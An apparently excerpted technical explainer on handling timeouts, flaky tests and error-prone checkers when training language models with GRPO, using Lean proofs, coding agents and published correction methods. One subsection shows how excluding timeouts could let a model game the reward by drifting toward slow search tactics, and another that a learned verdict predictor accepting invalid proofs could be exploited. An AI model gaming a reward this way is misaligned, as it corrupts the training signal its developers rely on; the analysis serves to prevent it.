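Retrying only the checks that time out adds little worker time. In the training setup of Milikic and colleagues, 64 workers took about 420 seconds to check a batch of 1,024 proofs with a 60-second limit per proof, or about 26,880 seconds of worker time. About 3.6% of checks timed out, which is 37 proofs per batch. Rerunning those 37 with the same limit would add at most 2,220 seconds, or about 8%. Rerunning every proof in the batch would double the total.

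A retry with the same limit only helps proofs that the server had slowed down, though. A proof that needs 90 seconds on an idle machine needs a larger limit. With a limit of 600 seconds, the 37 reruns could take up to 22,200 seconds of worker time, or 83% more than the original batch. A training step in this setup took about 1,050 seconds, so even a single ten-minute proof near the end of the batch could noticeably delay the update. A limit of two or three times the original is a reasonable compromise, and the harness can start the reruns while other workers are still on their first checks.

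Rerunning a test suite that timed out before any test failed is safer than rerunning failed tests. The first run gave no result, so the rerun doesn't give a faulty program a second chance at a test it had already failed. If the rerun uses a longer time limit, that limit should still apply to every program in the group.

Retries also remove some of the pressure toward quick answers. If the model's proofs get longer, more of them time out and the reruns take more worker time, so a rise in reruns per batch deserves attention even if rewards look stable.

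### Margins around a limit

Some tasks include a time limit as part of the problem. If the limit is 2 seconds, two equally fast programs may record 1.95 and 2.05 seconds and receive opposite rewards. With a margin around the limit, the harness treats both results as uncertain and either reruns the programs or discards the verdicts.

Repeated runs show how wide the uncertain band must be. The team takes 200 stored programs that run for about 2 seconds, runs each five times on different days, and divides each time by that program's median. Suppose 99% of these ratios lie between 0.9 and 1.2. A program with a median of 2 seconds will then nearly always record between 1.8 and 2.4 seconds, so the harness can treat times in that range as uncertain. It can accept a correct program that records less than 1.8 seconds and reject one that records more than 2.4. To distinguish uncertain times from rejections,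 it has to let programs run for 2.4 seconds instead of stopping them at 2.

For a program inside the band, the harness runs it five more times and compares the median with 2 seconds. If 3% of 10,000 programs fall in the band, this means 1,500 extra runs, or less than an hour of processor time. A few programs will have medians so close to 2 seconds that even this doesn't settle the verdict, and the harness can leave them out of the update. (For rewards based on measured speed, the margin comes from timing an unchanged program, as described earlier.)

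Lean proofs need a margin only above the time limit, because only timeouts are uncertain. A proof that passes after 59 seconds is as valid as one that passes after two, so discarding it would lose a correct answer. Raising the limit from 60 seconds to 90 covers a slowdown by a factor of 1.5, but verdicts on proofs that take about 90 seconds can still vary.

A count of the work done can show which timeouts are worth a rerun. On the machine in the earlier example, Lean used 8,000 heartbeats per second, so an uninterrupted minute of elaboration would use about 480,000. If a check hit a one-minute limit after only 100,000 heartbeats, the server was probably slow and a rerun may well succeed. The kernel check is an exception because it can run for a long time while adding few heartbeats, so the log should record which stage Lean had reached.

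Unlike rerunning outputs, setting them aside leaves the model with no feedback on answers inside the band. If the model starts to write more of these answers, the amount of useful training data shrinks. Anthropic's gap between guaranteed memory and the kill limit avoids this problem because it lets a container briefly exceed its allocation without discarding anything.

### What to do with a verdict that never arrived

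Some checks still have no result after the last retry. The harness can score them as 0, leave them out of the loss, or drop the whole group. Leaving them out of the loss also requires a rule for whether they still count toward the group's mean and standard deviation.

The table shows the GRPO advantages for two groups of eight proofs. In the first group, the checker accepts three proofs, rejects four and times out on one. In the second, all eight proofs are correct, but the checker times out on one.

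| Treatment of the timeout | First group: accepted / rejected / timed out | Second group: accepted / timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as 0 | +1.29 / −0.77 / −0.77 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| Leave it out of the loss but keep it in the statistics | +1.29 / −0.77 / no update | +0.38 / no update |
| Remove it before computing the statistics | +1.15 / −0.87 / no update | 0 / no update |
| Drop the group | no update | no update |

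*ScienceIDE* (2026), which describes a system for training agents on scientific software, includes attempts that ran out of budget when computing the group's baseline but excludes them from the loss. In the second group, the timed-out proof's advantage of −2.65 would then have no effect on training. But the other seven would still get +0.38 each, although the group contains no wrong answer to compare them with. Removing the timeout before computing the baseline avoids this.

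*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) discards failed attempts before computing the group's statistics, but only if the server caused the failure. It trains agents on AppWorld, a benchmark where they write code to operate simulated apps. If an agent writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory, the attempt scores 0. If the server kills a worker because another agent on the same machine took all the memory, the harness discards the attempt. The server uses rules of thumb to assign fault, and these will sometimes be wrong when an agent runs arbitrary code. Attributing an agent's failure to the server would make the group's results look too good.

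This server layer, which also repairs workers and isolates attempts from each other, seems to have a large effect. Similar runs leveled off at a task-completion score of about 47 before it existed and reached 73 to 74 afterwards. The discarding rule may account for only a small part of this gain, because the new layer also prevented silent corruption of the environment. The training code did not log how many attempts it discarded, and nobody retrained the model with those attempts scored as 0.

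#### Why excluding timeouts removes the pressure against slow answers

Scoring timeouts as 0 trains the model to raise the share of all its answers that pass. Removing them before computing the statistics changes the goal. Let F be 1 if the check finishes and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the average reward among finished answers. For large groups without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update is

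E[F(r − m) ∇log π].

This is the gradient of m, multiplied by the share of answers that finish. The update therefore raises the share of *finished* answers that are correct, and it no longer matters how many answers finish.

Suppose one version of a model writes 40% correct proofs and 60% wrong ones, and all of them finish. Another version writes 10% correct proofs, 10% wrong ones, and 80% that run until the harness stops them. Counting the stopped proofs as failures gives scores of 40% and 10%. Discarding them gives 40% and 50%, so training would favor the version that proves a quarter as many theorems. A model could move toward the second version by using a slow search tactic whenever it would otherwise write a wrong proof.

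*SWE-Master* (2026) reports a failure that fits this analysis. When its training code excluded attempts that timed out or were too long from the loss, the reward fell and training collapsed. Adjusting the reward of such attempts instead kept training stable. DeepSWE is an earlier coding agent whose developers had recommended excluding them, but the two systems differ in other ways too, so the disagreement doesn't show that exclusion always fails. In both cases the limit also applied to the agent's own work, where a timeout is stronger evidence about the agent than a timeout in the checker is.

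Another option is to score a timeout below a failed attempt. For coding tasks, *Explore More, Drift Less* gives a reward of −0.2 to an attempt that crashes, times out or produces no usable patch, and 0 to a patch that fails the tests. This discourages unfinished work, but it would be a poor choice for Lean timeouts. When Milikic and colleagues reran theirs, more than half of those with a known outcome were valid proofs.

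Dropping the whole group is simple but wasteful. If 3.6% of checks time out independently, 25% of groups of eight contain at least one timeout. Fewer groups are dropped if timeouts cluster on a few theorems, but then the model hardly trains on those theorems. Dropping groups makes sense after an outage that affected most of the checks, when the remaining verdicts are also suspect.

#### Replacing a missing verdict with a prediction

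Milikic and colleagues trained language models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof, and ran them on a GPU while Lean checked the same batch. When the predictors finished, after 90 seconds on average, the harness kept the Lean verdicts it already had and used predictions for the rest. This made training steps about 31% shorter. After one pass through the training data, the model trained this way solved 62.2% of MiniF2F problems on the first attempt, compared with 62.4% when trained on Lean verdicts with the 60-second limit. A third run, which used only Lean with a 13-second limit to match the 90-second scoring time, reached 59.8%.

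The main risk is that the predictor can accept an invalid proof that Lean would reject. On a separate test set, it classified 87.8% of proofs correctly and accepted 97.4% of the valid ones, which implies that it also accepted about 19% of the invalid ones. One pass of training may be too short for a model to learn which invalid proofs the predictor accepts. Over a longer run, a team would need to use Lean to check a sample of the proofs the predictor accepted.

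### The backward correction

If the team knows the checker's error rates, it can try to correct for them without knowing which verdicts are wrong. With ρ₀ and ρ₁ again as the false acceptance and false rejection rates, the average verdict is (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R\* + ρ₀. Cai and colleagues solve this for the correct reward R\*, put the observed verdict r in place of the average, and use the result as the new reward:

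r̂ = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. The checker accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so a correct answer's average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, which is its true reward. The checker accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time, so a wrong answer's average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, which is also its true reward.

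Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction. If the checker accepts three answers of eight, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.393 and a standard deviation of 0.692, and an accepted answer's advantage is (1.286 − 0.393)/0.692 ≈ +1.29, the same as without the correction. This happens with any correction that multiplies all rewards in a group by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract the average of the other answers' rewards and divide by a number that stays fixed or changes slowly during training, instead of the group's standard deviation.

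For a sound proof checker, ρ₀ = 0, so the correction divides every reward by 1 − ρ₁, which acts like a slightly higher learning rate.

The correction is more effective if the team knows the error rate for each problem. In the earlier example of two theorems that push one parameter in opposite directions, the checker rejected 60% of correct proofs of the second. Dividing that theorem's rewards by 0.4 restores its full effect on the parameter and the correct overall direction. It also multiplies the variance of those rewards by 6.25. If the team overestimates the error rate, the divisor is too small and the variance grows further. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, overestimates did more harm than underestimates.

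### The forward weights

Their second method needs only ρ₁. It multiplies ∇log π by a weight w₁ for accepted answers and w₀ for rejected ones, with the weights chosen so that a correct answer has an average weight of zero:

(1 − ρ₁)w₁ + ρ₁w₀ = 0.

The weights w₁ = ρ₁ and w₀ = −(1 − ρ₁) satisfy this. The average weight of a wrong answer is then

ρ₀ρ₁ − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − ρ₁) = −(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

So the average reward is zero for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, so it points in the same direction as if correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0.

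For Lean with ρ₁ = 0.03, an accepted proof gets +0.03 and a rejected one −0.97, so the model learns almost entirely from rejections. This helps on an easy theorem. If one of eight correct proofs times out, it gets −0.97 instead of the −2.65 it would get under GRPO. On a hard theorem with only one correct proof among the eight, the forward method gives that proof +0.03 instead of GRPO's +2.65, so it becomes more probable mainly because the other seven become less probable. The method is right on average but is probably a noisy way to learn rare proofs.

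The forward weights differ from the plain verdict only by the constant 1 − ρ₁. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant does not change the expected update before clipping. It matters in practice because groups are small and clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. Subtracting the group's mean would remove the constant, so they also skip that step.

### Results of the corrections

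Cai and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The primary checker compared final answers by fixed rules and sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its form. The team estimated ρ₁ through *appeals*, in which a small language model rechecked a random tenth of the rejected answers. One version of the training used successful appeals only to change rewards, and another also used them to set the forward weights. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on one attempt.

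| Model | Before training | Rules only | Appeals | Appeals and forward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward weights improved on the rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts per problem, two models improved by 1.3 and 2.9 points, and the other two got slightly worse. Appeals without the weights lowered the single-attempt score of three models. An appeal retries a rejection with a second judge, which was unsound here and so probably rewarded some wrong answers too. Using the language model as the only judge was worse than the rules for every model.

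In another experiment, they corrupted correct verdicts with rates of ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2. With either correction, the Qwen and Llama models performed nearly as well as when trained with correct verdicts. Uncorrected training also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge across academic subjects, from 60.7% to 50.0%. The model scored 60.8% with the backward correction and 61.3% with the forward correction.

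It isn't clear that knowing the error rates produced these gains. Constant error rates leave the direction of the expected gradient unchanged, so the theory doesn't predict this much damage from uncorrected training. The corrected runs also skipped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which the uncorrected runs did. That change alone reduces the weight of rare false rejections and could explain part of the improvement. The comparison lacks a run that skips the division but assumes an error rate of zero.

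### When the error rate depends on the answer

Correcting rewards with a single average error rate doesn't remove the bias against slow answers, and the backward correction can increase it. Proofs A and B, for example, have acceptance probabilities of 1 and 0.7. The checker rejects 15% of the correct proofs overall, so the correction divides each reward by 0.85. This raises the average rewards from 1 and 0.7 to 1.18 and 0.82, and the push toward A from 0.075 to 0.088. Retries work far better than corrections for this kind of error.

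In principle, a team could divide the reward for each accepted proof by the probability that the verifier accepts it. B would then get 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 when it passes, for an average reward of 1. But estimating this probability requires running the verifier on the same proof repeatedly, and the team could use those runs as retries instead. The method also fails for the proofs that need it most. A proof that passes 5% of the time would get a reward of 20 when it passes, and one that never passes would get nothing.

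Cai and colleagues tested their corrections on errors that depend on the format of the answer. The checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. The same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. The model reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. These results are encouraging, although the difference in normalization applies here too, and a model can avoid a rejected format more easily than a time limit.

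### Estimating false rejections from reruns

Lean doesn't need a language model as the appeals judge. The harness can rerun a random fraction s of the timeouts with a much larger limit. If N of the reruns succeed and the checker had accepted P proofs within the normal limit, the estimate is

ρ₁ ≈ (N/s) / (N/s + P).

In Milikic and colleagues' experiment, Lean accepted about 15,000 proofs within 60 seconds and timed out on 870. Rerunning a tenth of the timeouts with a ten-minute limit would have meant 87 checks, of which about 46 would have succeeded. Multiplying those successes by ten gives an estimate that 460/(460 + 15,000) ≈ 3.0% of the proofs Lean could accept within ten minutes timed out at 60 seconds. The 95% interval is about 2.4% to 3.6%, and rerunning all 870 gives the same 3.0%. The 87 reruns would take at most 14.5 hours of worker time, compared with 145 for all 870.

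When Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct, so these appeals avoid the false acceptances an unsound judge can make. The estimate is still a lower bound, because some correct proofs need more than ten minutes. Cai and colleagues smooth their estimate by weighting the latest batch 10% and the previous estimate 90%, so it follows changes in the model's answers. For Lean, separate estimates for easy and hard theorems would be more useful than one average, since the timeouts are probably concentrated among the hard ones.

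### Choosing by type of checker

| Situation | First choice | If that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lean check stopped by the clock, or worker crash | Rerun and accept any success | Exclude server faults before computing the statistics; score proofs that are slow on idle machines as 0 |
| Lean check stopped at the heartbeat limit | Score as 0 if the limit is deliberate | Raise the limit, since a retry gives the same result |
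| SMT solver timeout or "unknown" | Try a few seeds or reordered queries and accept any proof | Score as 0 |
| Flaky test suite | Repair or quarantine the tests | Require a majority of three, for passes as well as failures |
| Container killed | Score as 0 if the program used up its own memory | Exclude before computing the statistics if another job caused it |
| Run time close to a limit that is part of the task | Rerun inside a measured band and use the median | Leave out results that remain unclear |
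| Error rate differs by problem but not by answer | Backward correction without group standardization | Improve the checker for the worst problems |

This budget for 10,000 Lean verdicts uses Milikic and colleagues' rates where they exist. The first pass, with a 60-second limit, takes 73 worker-hours at about 26 seconds of worker time per proof. Lean accepts about 6,160 proofs and times out on 360. If the outcomes match the earlier audit, about 192 of the 360 are valid, so scoring all timeouts as 0 would penalize 3.0% of the proofs known to be correct.

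The team reruns the 360 timed-out proofs with a limit of 180 seconds. Suppose that 220 finish, after 110 seconds on average, and 140 time out again (all three figures are invented). The reruns take 13.7 worker-hours and, if 58% of the finished proofs are valid, recover about 128 correct ones. The team then sends 14 of the remaining 140 proofs to a ten-minute audit, which takes at most 2.3 worker-hours and would find about six valid proofs. Scaled up to all 140, that is roughly 64 correct proofs still without a reward, or 1.0%.

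In total, the team spends up to 16 extra worker-hours, 22% more than before, and reduces false rejections from 3.0% to about 1.0%. Rerunning all 360 with a ten-minute limit would recover the other 64, but could take 60 worker-hours. Whether to score the 140 unfinished proofs as 0 or exclude them depends on what the team wants the model to learn. Since they ran for three minutes without finishing, most are probably slow on any machine, and scoring them 0 still trains the model, to some extent, to write fewer like them.

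For 10,000 programs, half of them correct, with flaky tests, the majority rule at the rates used earlier needs about 21,400 test runs and reduces wrong verdicts from 750 to about 176. That is about 114% more runs than testing each program once, compared with 22% more for Lean, because the harness has to recheck passes as well as failures.
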